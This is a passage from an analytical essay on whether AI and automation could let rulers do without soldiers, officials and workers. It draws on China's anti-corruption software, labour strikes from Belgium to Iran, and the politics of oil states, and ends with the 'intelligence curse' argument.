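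There is only weak evidence for the common claim that officials shut down Zero Trust because it worked too well. The local governments that dropped it did not answer Chen's questions, so the explanation comes mostly from researchers who had built it, some of them anonymous. The system also did not catch an extraordinary number of people. Its 8,721 cases came from places that covered 1% of the country's administrative area, and equalled about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million party members and government employees the party disciplined over the same period. Most of the people it caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. It also explained its conclusions poorly, so investigators had to check them, and disciplinary officials spent many hours labelling old cases to train it.

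The episode does show that monitoring needed the help of the people it monitored. No officials in Xiushui were willing to hand over the necessary data, though a disciplinary official there said that they usually did so "with a bit of pressure". Local leaders who wanted the system gone could stop using it, and Beijing let them. In this case officials protected themselves by using their power to refuse, which probably harmed the public.

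Beijing has since returned to the idea in a narrower form. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that eight government agencies issued guidelines in 2026 for using AI to find signs of bid-rigging in public tenders and to supervise the committees that award contracts. In Zhejiang province, investigators detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets, in January 2025 after software flagged several suspicious projects. He had taken bribes from bidders to pay off committee members, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) records several other cases from the same system. These accounts come largely from Chinese state media, which had reason to publicise successes but not false alarms. A tool that examines tenders may last longer than one that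 examines the bank accounts of officials' families, because it threatens fewer officials.

### Replacing the officials

Two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. Gunitsky and Schneier contrast her protest with an October 2024 remark by Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT. Simonyan said a growing number of RT's presenters did not exist, because AI had generated their faces and voices. She has also said such presenters need no salary and cannot be arrested.

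Generated newsreaders cannot protest, but Ovsyannikova was not a presenter. With a generated newsreader, she would have had no live set to run onto, but she would still have had a job in which she could tamper with the broadcast. To remove that risk, RT would have to automate the editors too, and then whoever checked the automated editors' work. Replacing one person shifts the opportunity to refuse to other staff, including the engineers who maintain the software.

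Some governments talk about automating on a much larger scale. Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace an estimated half of the country's officials, or slightly more, but gave no schedule. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates set a target for AI agents working on their own to run half of the federal government's operations by 2028. But "half of operations" is vague. If agents handled every licence renewal and parking fine, they might account for half of all transactions while the same people still made every important decision.

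The AI that Russian officials already use reportedly has a more limited role. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, announced in July 2026 that software now lets its staff go through terabytes of video quickly and had identified hundreds of suspects. The software makes each investigator more productive, so the committee may come to need fewer of them, but investigators still decide what to do with the results.

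The United States has similarly had large ambitions and small results. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, began running sensitive government data through AI programs. An official who had followed its work told The Washington Post that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". By September, DOGE had saved little money and had few successful examples of automation, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025). It had pushed out many civil servants, but mostly without replacing them with machines.

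American agencies have nevertheless continued to adopt AI. In April 2026 the government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than in the Biden administration's final list. Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) finds many plans to hand sensitive functions to AI, in areas including individual freedom and nuclear reactor safety. The total counts projects rather than jobs, so a tool that drafts letters counts as much as one that decides who gets a benefit. It shows that agencies are adopting AI quickly, but not how many officials could no longer stop the work by refusing an order.

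Schneier and Sanders argue that replacing civil servants with AI would let a leader redirect the state faster. To change how a human agency behaves, a president has to persuade its staff or replace tens of thousands of people, which takes years. With AI doing the work, a single change to its instructions could favour one group over another in a welfare programme, alter whom an immigration agency detains first, or determine which companies a regulator ignores. They concede that an elected government could use the same speed to carry out what its voters asked for. But each election would matter more, because the winner would inherit a bureaucracy that offered no resistance.

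An automated tax authority would have begun auditing the people on Nixon's list, instead of leaving it in a safe, unless its designers had made the software reject such requests. Far fewer people would have known about the request and been able to leak it. Designers could build in such refusals, and Davidson and colleagues propose rules for the legitimate use of AI, with technical measures to enforce them. An AI official that rejected every unlawful order would be a more dependable check than Walters, who might have given in under pressure. But the leader it was meant to check would have a strong reason to rewrite its rules, and whether he could do so would depend on who else had to approve the change.

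### False alarms and hidden opinions

Monitoring would also have problems even if every official cooperated. Lian and his co-author, Jason Anastasopoulos, stress that serious opponents are rare. Suppose a million people include 1,000 opponents, and software misjudges 1% of opponents and 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 opponents and misses ten. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 people, so only about 9% of those it flags are opponents.

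If a stricter setting cut the false alarms to one in a thousand but missed 300 opponents, the police would get a list of 700 opponents and 999 other people. The government would overlook nearly a third of the people it fears, but the looser setting would anger thousands of innocent people and overwhelm the police. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments alternate between such settings, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash.

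Their main example is China's Health Code app, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the covid pandemic. It wrongly confined some people, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest about frozen bank accounts. Protests against the covid restrictions spread nationwide that November, and Beijing dropped most of them in December. This reversal is weak evidence about software settings, because the economy was suffering and the virus had become very hard to contain. The Henan case is stronger evidence, because local officials used a disease-control tool to hide a scandal from their superiors, which is the kind of betrayal that automation is supposed to prevent.

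A more accurate system produces fewer false alarms, and a government can check the flagged people a second time, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If a second test had the same 1% error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 980 opponents and 100 others would remain. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since two programs may well flag the same innocent behaviour. But much of the sifting that would overwhelm a police force is reading and comparing records, which AI does cheaply.

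A larger share of the software's flags would also be correct if a ruler used it to look for corrupt officials, because corruption is not rare. If 100,000 out of a million officials took bribes, software with the same error rate would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 honest ones, so about 92% of its flags would be correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works better when a state already has a file on the person, and every government has files on its own staff. But officials who are plotting a coup are as rare as dissidents, so a search for them would again flag mostly innocent people. Punishing everyone it flagged might make loyal officials disloyal.

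More computing power does not help a regime much if people hide what they think. In a 2023 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Repression teaches people to avoid dangerous subjects, so their data contain less information about their real opinions, and AI trained on those data gets worse at recognising dissent. In Yang's experiment on a dataset of censorship in China, the AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people said what they really thought, and adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

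A recent episode fits this pattern, though it does not test it. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese social media discussions of "150 years old" rose sharply before the authorities suppressed them. The censors were not prepared for the phrase but caught up quickly. A few hours' delay is harmless for a topic like longevity, but it could endanger a government if people used the time to organise a protest.

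Yang also found that autocrats can get around the dilemma by training their AI on writing from the free world, which is an uncomfortable result for democracies. People there write openly about subjects that people in China avoid. Today's language models learn from a great deal of such text, so they may have less of this problem than the system in his experiment did. They would still have to infer the beliefs of an official who has been careful for twenty years never to write them down. Any bribes he takes are easier to trace, because the money has to go somewhere, whatever he says about the party.

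## Workers whose labour rulers could not do without

Soldiers and officials can disobey a ruler's orders. Most workers never receive orders from the ruler, but rulers depend on what workers produce, which gives workers influence in three ways. They can strike. They can have skills the economy needs, which gives the state a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They can also earn wages that the state taxes.

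Strictly speaking, workers refuse to cooperate only when they strike. A government that builds schools because factories need literate workers is protecting its own income, and would do so even if no worker had ever threatened anything. Wage taxes also give a government a reason to look after workers without any threat from them, since employees can hardly withhold taxes that employers deduct from their pay. A ruler who stops needing skilled, taxable workers can therefore neglect them without first defeating them.

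Rulers have sometimes granted the vote in return for taxes. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites research suggesting that when governments raised taxes to pay for wars, citizens demanded the vote in return. But most governments began taxing ordinary wages after workers had already gained the vote. In the United States, the number of people paying federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and most of them had long had the vote. Wage taxes therefore do little to explain how workers first got the vote, but they help explain why governments have cared about employment since. Income tax and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages, now provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries.

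### The Belgian general strike of 1893

Before 1893, only Belgian men who paid enough tax could vote, and they made up about 2% of the population. The Belgian Workers' Party, founded in 1885, wanted one vote for every man. On 11 April 1893 parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the next day the party's leaders, under pressure from angry members, endorsed a general strike. By 14 April, 15,000 miners near Mons and workers at 65 factories in Verviers had stopped work, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. About 200,000 people eventually took part, and security forces killed at least 13. On 17 April Paul Janson, a radical member of parliament, invited the socialist leaders to negotiate. Parliament extended the vote to all adult men the following day.

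Belgium's electorate grew to more than 21% of the population, according to the Belgian Senate's *1893 à 1918*. But parliament gave extra votes to some older heads of household, to men with property or savings, and to educated men. In the 1894 election the Catholic Party won 68% of the seats with 53% of the vote, while the socialists entered parliament with 28 members.

The Senate's history attributes the reform to a compromise between politicians and omits the strike. But the timing suggests that the strike mattered, because parliament had put off reform for years and rejected it on 11 April, then passed a version of it a week later. It is less clear why parliament gave in. A six-day stoppage is expensive but does not ruin a country, and ministers also feared a revolution. If that fear mattered more than the lost production, a government with reliable machines for controlling crowds might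 have refused reform even though it still needed its miners.

Later strikes also show that being needed did not guarantee workers equal votes. In 1902 Belgian workers held an even larger strike against the extra votes. Civic guards shot six demonstrators dead in Leuven, and parliament rejected the reform. In 1913 about 350,000 workers struck again, but the First World War interrupted the campaign. Men gained equal votes in May 1919, when, according to the Belgian Senate, all three main parties agreed that the extra votes were no longer defensible.

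### Coal, oil and the power to stop a country

Miners were prominent in such strikes across Europe and the United States. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) attributes this to how coal was transported. Wood, wind and water power were spread across the countryside, but coal came from a few regions and reached cities and factories through a few railways, canals and ports. Workers at the main junctions could cut off a large part of a country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. They worked underground in pairs with little supervision, and many of their strikes defended this independence against mechanisation.

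Some of these strikes changed policy quickly. After German miners struck in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II dropped Chancellor Bismarck's hard line and supported labour reforms. Friedrich Engels had dismissed the general strike in 1873, arguing that workers organised enough to carry one out would already be strong enough to overthrow the state. Mitchell argues that the coal network made such strikes more practical, because workers no longer needed a single organisation covering every trade. A stoppage in the mines affected everyone who depended on coal, and strikes often spread to railways and docks.

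Mitchell developed the argument about oil in his 2011 book, *Carbon Democracy*. According to Labban's (2013) summary in *Book Review*, oil needs fewer workers per unit of energy, pipelines and pumps replace the people who loaded and stoked coal, and tankers can change their route. American aid to western Europe after 1945 weakened coal miners by subsidising refineries and oil-fired boilers. Oil workers could strike too, but they were usually fewer and farther from the industrial cities.

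In Britain, substituting oil for coal later helped the government defeat a miners' strike. In early 1974 a miners' dispute forced much of industry onto a three-day week, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over it and lost. Before the strike of 1984–85, Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal, and during the strike power stations burned much more oil. The miners went back to work after a year without an agreement. Oil was only part of the reason they lost, because the miners were also divided and many in Nottinghamshire had kept working.

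Labban objects that Mitchell attributes too much to the physical properties of fuels and too little to workers' organisations and alliances. He also finds it strange that workers supposedly could not sabotage the oil network when governments and companies could. He points out that Mitchell uses "democracy" to mean both making effective demands for equality and governing people through their consent in a way that limits such demands. Mitchell associates coal with the first meaning and oil with the second, so he can accept that elections survived the shift from coal to oil.

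Political rights can outlast the leverage that helped to win them, which is important for the argument about AI. Belgian women gained the vote in national elections in 1948, as western Europe was turning to oil, and no government there abolished elections because miners had lost their power over the energy supply. But people there still did nearly all the other work, including serving as soldiers and officials, so the switch to oil removed only a small part of their leverage.

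### Garfinkel's case that democracy may be temporary

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, who researches the governance of AI, asks what would happen if all human labour lost its value. He starts from the premise that democracy is unusual. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends of similar length, such as the spread of democracy in ancient Greece, reversed. On its own, this is weak evidence that modern democracy will decline, because a few examples do not show how often long trends reverse.

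Garfinkel's next premise is that industry gave elites less to fear from democracy. He draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose formal model treats the vote as a concession by elites who fear revolution. Farmers can divide a landowner's estate among themselves and keep farming it, but a car factory is worth little in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from some policies poor voters wanted, such as free schools.

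He also argues that industry made it more dangerous for elites to refuse reform. Crowds gather more easily in cities, mass armies arm ordinary people (as Andreski also noted), and unrest in one place can stop production in many others.

Garfinkel's last premise is that automation would reverse these changes. Like 80,000 Hours, he expects strikes and uprisings to lose their power. He adds that owners would have more to lose from elections, because people living on welfare payments would have more reason to vote for redistribution. He concludes that a major decline in democracy is more likely than not, although he warns that the theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases.

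How much owners would have to lose depends partly on whether AI wealth is more like land or a business that can move abroad. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks digital know-how can be used almost anywhere, which would make its owners less afraid of taxes and more willing to accept democracy. Von Knebel suggests that computing power may be more like an oil field, which cannot be moved abroad. An owner can copy a model's files to another country in hours, but moving a data centre takes much longer, so each may be right about a different part of the industry.

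### Which workers each technology needed

Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that democracy's prospects have depended on which workers machines made valuable. In the early factories, unskilled labourers replaced artisans. Boix (2023) reports in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that skilled workers fell from 39% of the American manufacturing workforce in 1850 to 23% in 1910, and that labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Because wealth was so unequal, property owners feared how a poor majority would vote. By 1914 only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote.

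In the twentieth century, assembly lines and electric motors increased demand for people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average annual pay in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, much faster than prices. Incomes gradually became more equal, and after 1945 democracy became secure in most rich countries. Computers then replaced much routine work and raised demand for graduates. American labour productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016, while median earnings stayed flat.

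In Boix's account, workers became less threatening to the rich as their pay rose, whereas in Mitchell's, miners won reforms because they could do damage. Belgium in 1893 fits Mitchell's account better, because strikers won the vote while the country was still very unequal. But propertied and educated men got extra votes, which is what Boix's theory would predict from an elite that feared redistribution.

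Boix considers two possible futures. In one, AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, who gain along with the owners of capital while other workers lose. In the other, AI replaces all workers and only the owners gain. Either way, companies that employ few people have less reason to support public education and health care, which gave twentieth-century employers productive workers.

Boix still thinks democracy is unlikely to collapse in rich countries. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with income per person above $10,000 (in 1996 dollars). Elections also give politicians a reason to help people whom AI harms, by retraining them or even blocking the technology. He adds that this works only if wealthy donors do not control the politicians. The richest 0.01% of American households provided 40% of federal campaign contributions in 2012, compared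 with 10–15% until the early 1990s.

Nearly all rich democracies have needed their workers. Boix notes that the few rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters, whose income depends much less on their citizens' work. We therefore cannot tell from the survival of rich democracies whether wealth would still protect democracy if machines produced that wealth.

Von Knebel reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and expects automation to weaken most of those causes. He describes one path to dictatorship in which inequality rises and elites stop needing workers, and another in which elites stop needing soldiers. He worries that citizens could become irrelevant, and thinks irrelevance would be harder to fight than exploitation.

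He also identifies a weakness in the argument about skills. The benefits of schools took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner had little reason to support them. Employers' need for skills could produce public education only if a government acted for employers as a group or responded to voters who wanted schools anyway.

Von Knebel doubts that elites accepted democracy mainly out of fear of being overthrown, partly because countries with more guns in private hands are not generally more democratic. If correct, this would weaken one of Garfinkel's premises. But Belgian workers frightened parliament mostly by stopping work and filling the streets, and rates of gun ownership do not measure the ability to do either. Von Knebel also concentrates on reforms that rulers started or assisted and sets revolutions aside, which may make fear look less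 important than it was.

### Does development cause democracy?

Garfinkel and Boix both rely on a connection between economic development and democracy. Rich countries are much more often democratic than poor ones, but that does not prove that growing richer makes a country democratic. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, mainly from 1960 to 2000. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial past. The connection between income and democracy then disappeared. They concluded that much earlier events had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

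Boix made a similar comparison for 1900 to 2017 and found that higher income and greater equality were both still associated with democracy. The longer period may explain much of the disagreement, because most rich countries were already democratic by 1960 and their later growth could not make them much more so. But the association between income and democracy could also arise because democracy raises income. Von Knebel cites a 2019 study by Acemoglu and others which found that becoming democratic raised income per person by about 20%.

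If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, wealth from AI would do little to protect democracy, but Garfinkel's claim that the end of the industrial economy would undermine democracy would also have less support. If Boix is right, growth might help democracy while greater inequality harmed it. Neither study separates the effect of rulers' dependence on workers from the effects of income and schooling, because all three rose together in most countries.

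### Why pensioners keep their influence

The political influence of pensioners is a strong objection to the idea that people without economic value must lose their political power. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. In July 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners. It restored the payment to most of them in June 2025, after heavy losses in local elections. Pensioners could not have gone on strike, but they vote at higher rates than younger people.

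A possible answer is that pensioners' votes count only because other people uphold elections. Officials count the votes, police and soldiers accept the result, and a government that cancelled an election might face a general strike. Working people also have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If rulers no longer needed anyone's work, pensioners might lose their influence along with everybody else.

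Black workers in the American South lost the vote even though landowners depended heavily on their labour. After the federal government stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, white politicians gradually drove them out of elections. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Violence, debt and laws that punished people for leaving their jobs made refusing to work so dangerous that being needed gave these workers little protection.

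This supports the answer about pensioners, because it shows that voting rights need someone to defend them. But it also weakens the premise that rulers make concessions to people whose work they need, since rulers may use force instead. The defender of voting rights also does not have to be a worker whose labour is valuable. The federal government had once protected Black voters with troops, and a court or army loyal to the constitution could likewise protect voters without jobs.

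### How much work AI has replaced

By late 2026, AI had not displaced workers on a large scale. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026) found an employment gap mainly among the young. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census data from 2026.

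The Census figure counts both firms that draft a few emails with a chatbot and firms that have automated a department, so it does not measure how much labour AI has replaced. The gap among young workers is more worrying, but it is not a direct measure of bargaining power. People a company never hires cannot strike against it, but the experienced staff who remain may become harder to replace. Workers had also lost much of their organised strength before AI spread. According to Boix, the share of American workers in unions fell from about a third just after the Second World War to about 10% now.

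A small workforce can have great leverage if nobody can do without it. Containers replaced most of the people who once loaded ships by hand, but the dockworkers who remained could still stop much of US trade. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and employers offered them a pay rise of about 62% over six years. They also used their leverage to slow their own replacement by winning restrictions on port automation in their final contract.

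A better measure of lost bargaining power would be how long employers can keep operating during a strike. If software let a bank or insurer work normally for months without its staff, those employees would be in the same position as the British miners in 1984, even if none had yet lost a job.

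## What oil-rich rulers still needed from their populations

Oil-funded rentier states are the closest precedent for governments that do not need their people's taxes. As Mitchell argued, oil takes fewer workers than coal, and in many countries the money from selling it goes straight to the government. If the argument about AI is right, their rulers should have been able to neglect almost everyone else. Some did, but all of them still needed particular groups of people, many of them foreigners.

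### How oil money might weaken accountability

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, set out three explanations for why oil states are so often dictatorships. The first is the rentier effect, in which a government with oil income can keep taxes low, so people demand less of it, and can also buy supporters and crowd out independent organisations. The second is the repression effect, in which oil pays for police and soldiers. The third is the modernisation effect, in which oil wealth fails to bring the education and specialised jobs that gave workers elsewhere more bargaining power.

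Ross then tested whether oil and dictatorship go together, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and estimated an equation of this form:

democracy = *a* + *b* × oil exports + other influences

Ross measured oil exports as a percentage of national income five years before the democracy score. The other influences include average income, religion and the country's democracy score five years earlier. He estimated *b* at −0.035, so a country such as Kuwait or Angola, whose oil exports came to about 45% of national income, would score roughly 1.5 points lower than a similar country with no oil exports. The estimated effect is larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, the model predicts that finding $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if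 it were $8,000.

Ross had less success in showing why. If low taxes are part of the explanation, adding taxation to his model should shrink the estimated effect of oil. It did, but only by 17%. Adding government spending shrank it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. The link between taxes and democracy also weakened when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever made people demand a say in how governments spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but no pressure for democracy. This evidence only weakly supports the idea that rulers share power because they need taxpayers.

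### The dispute over two centuries of data

Oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, which makes the effect of oil hard to isolate. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, as Acemoglu and colleagues did for income. Ross reported in a footnote that his result for oil disappeared when he did this. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based a study on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. Of the 53 oil- or mineral-reliant countries they examined, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

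Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that two centuries was the wrong period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards foreign companies took most of the profit from the developing world's oil. Governments then nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often.

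They also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted their 53 cases. Oil states did become slightly more democratic over time, but other countries, which Haber and Menaldo had left out of the comparison, became much more so. In this account, oil mostly helped dictators survive a period when many other dictators fell.

Andersen and Ross found a fairly small effect, and its size depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. They also concede that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

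Falling production provides another test, because a ruler whose oil is running out should start to need his people again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracked 36 countries past their peak year of production. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about nine points out of 100 above the trend among these producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common. That order of events fits the theory, though something else that happened around the time of the peaks could explain the rise in democracy. The former producers were also still much less democratic than countries without oil.

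Oil seems to protect rulers who already face weak opposition. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders from 1950 to 2010, which found that giant oil discoveries helped leaders stay in office only where democracy was weak. Large discoveries cut autocrats' risk of overthrow by 30–50%, according to *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024). But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, also has not changed as the theory predicts, according to Swenson and Schmoll in *Ballots over Barrels*, though a few years is a short test.

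### The workers who stopped Iran's oil

In 1978 Iran was the world's fourth-largest oil producer, and Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had spent much of its oil income on his army. The oil industry employed only about 2.3% of Iran's workers, or 4.5% including subcontractors' staff, according to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Jafari (2014) also found in *Reasons to Revolt* that these workers knew how much they could disrupt.

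A strike that autumn cut production from 5.8 million barrels a day to 1.1 million in November, according to Resources' *OPEC and the World Oil Market*. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported 37,000 strikers and government losses of about $60 million a day. The government offered more money. Many strikers went back to work to collect a 22% pay rise and avoid dismissal, according to UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978). But in December they walked out again and demanded that the shah leave.

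Force did not work much better. Soldiers made men in the Gachsaran and Aghajari oilfields work at bayonet point, and by mid-December those men were on strike too. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 workers resigned. By early January, Iran was producing only about a quarter of the 960,000 barrels a day it needed at home in winter, and the army and ministries were short of fuel. The shah left the country on 16 January 1979, and his government fell within a month.

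The strikes helped bring down the Shah, but so did months of huge demonstrations, and the monarchy fell when the armed forces declared themselves neutral. Still, Jafari knows of no other case in which oil strikes did so much to decide a revolution. The strikers had little say in what followed. Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, set up a committee that took over coordination of the strikes, and the new state later dissolved the workers' councils.

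Saudi Arabia's rulers also faced oil strikes but kept control. In October 1953 the authorities arrested men who were petitioning Aramco, the American-owned oil company, for better conditions, and some 13,000 workers went on strike for about two weeks. The government sent in troops, and the company later raised wages. After more unrest in 1956, King Saud banned strikes. The workers had enough leverage to improve their pay, but without a wider uprising they could not win political rights.

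Iran also needed foreign technicians. Foreigners rose from 4% of the oil industry's white-collar staff in 1968 to 13% in 1977. After the revolution, the new government reportedly struggled to produce even 3.5 million barrels a day. *Iran's Oil Workers* (MERIP, 1980) lists the absence of foreign technicians among the reported causes, along with sabotage, flooding and a shortage of spare parts after an American boycott. Production figures had become a state secret, so outsiders could not tell how much each cause mattered.

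### Guards and protectors from abroad

Oil money lets a ruler hire foreigners to control crowds. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, while most of the country's citizens are thought to be Shia. The police force has long recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria. During mass protests in 2011, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police entered Bahrain to guard important sites, and Bahrain's own forces cleared the protesters' camp two days later.

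Abu Dhabi tried to buy a military force. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, was assembling an 800-man battalion of foreigners there under a $529 million contract. The battalion's possible tasks included putting down revolts. Many of the recruits were Colombian, and Prince reportedly wanted no Muslims because he doubted that they would kill other Muslims.

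Conscription in the Gulf suggests that rulers wanted something from their citizens that they could not buy from mercenaries, or at least did not trust mercenaries to provide. Qatar's government approved conscription in November 2013, and the United Arab Emirates introduced it in June 2014. Officials presented it partly as a way to build discipline and national loyalty among young men. The Emirates were soon fighting in Yemen, where one missile killed at least 45 of their soldiers in September 2015.

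Small oil states have also depended on foreign governments. In August 1990 the Iraqi army occupied Kuwait within two days, and the emir fled to Saudi Arabia. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in February 1991, and Kuwait contributed about $16 billion to the cost. Kuwait's oil had made it worth invading, and its population was too small to supply an adequate army even with oil money, but the oil also gave powerful countries a reason to help it.

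### Paying for quiet, then asking for taxes

As uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including housing, a minimum wage for government employees and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. The large protests that activists had called for in Riyadh did not take place. Police filled the streets on the planned day, so we cannot tell how much the spending contributed, but the king evidently thought his citizens' acquiescence was worth a great deal of money.

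Government spending became harder to afford when the price of oil fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016. In September 2016 the Saudi government cut state employees' allowances, but it restored them seven months later, after complaints and calls for protest online. It then introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020. In 2025 Oman passed the Gulf's first personal income tax, which will take 5% of high earnings from 2028.

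None of this has brought Saudis an elected parliament, so their experience so far fits Waterbury's observation better than the theory that taxpayers win representation. Taxing spending in shops also requires much less cooperation than assessing everyone's income. Still, the reversal over allowances shows that a monarchy without elections could be wary of offending employees whose work it often did not need.

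### Why Kuwait had a parliament and the Emirates did not

Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates both had enormous oil income per citizen, but only Kuwait developed a strong elected parliament. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb attributed the difference to the threat from Iraq. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed its territory, so the emir wanted support at home and recognition abroad. He agreed to a constitution in 1962, and voters elected a parliament the next year. The Emirates' rulers faced no comparable threat and created only an advisory council.

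According to Herb, Kuwait's parliament often obstructed private businesses because most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, and voters gained little from companies that hired mainly foreigners. Rulers in the Emirates could ignore such objections. They built ports, hotels and offices with migrant labour, and citizens became a small minority of the population. In his account, the emir of Kuwait needed his people's political support even though he did not need their taxes.

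That need did not protect the parliament permanently. Emirs closed it in 1976 and 1986, and it returned after the Iraqi occupation, when the ruling family again needed support. On 10 May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad dissolved a newly elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which leaves fewer people with a claim on the oil money. Iraq had stopped being a serious threat to Kuwait two decades earlier, so Herb's theory would predict a weaker parliament. But years of deadlock between ministers and members of parliament also gave the emir a reason to close it.

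### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the comparison from oil to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies look after people because people make money for them, and because people can threaten their power by voting or revolting.
2. Oil income removes most of the financial reason, so rulers of oil states have little to gain from making their people productive.
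3. AI that could do nearly every job would remove that reason everywhere. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and employers would not need staff.
4. Governments and employers would then stop investing in people. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind rivals that did not.
5. People without incomes could make few demands, and a revolt would have little chance against machines that did the work of soldiers and police.

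They expect this to be worse than the effect of oil, because AI keeps improving and does not run out. They suggest that an early sign of the curse would be other countries depending on AI companies for as much of their government revenue as oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In the average rich country, taxes on all companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in 2022.

The second step is true of some oil states but not others. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources each year between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine also point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three-quarters of people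 lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite $24 trillion of untapped minerals. Congo is a poor guide to what rulers do with a large and steady income, because untapped minerals produce no income and the country has been through decades of war.

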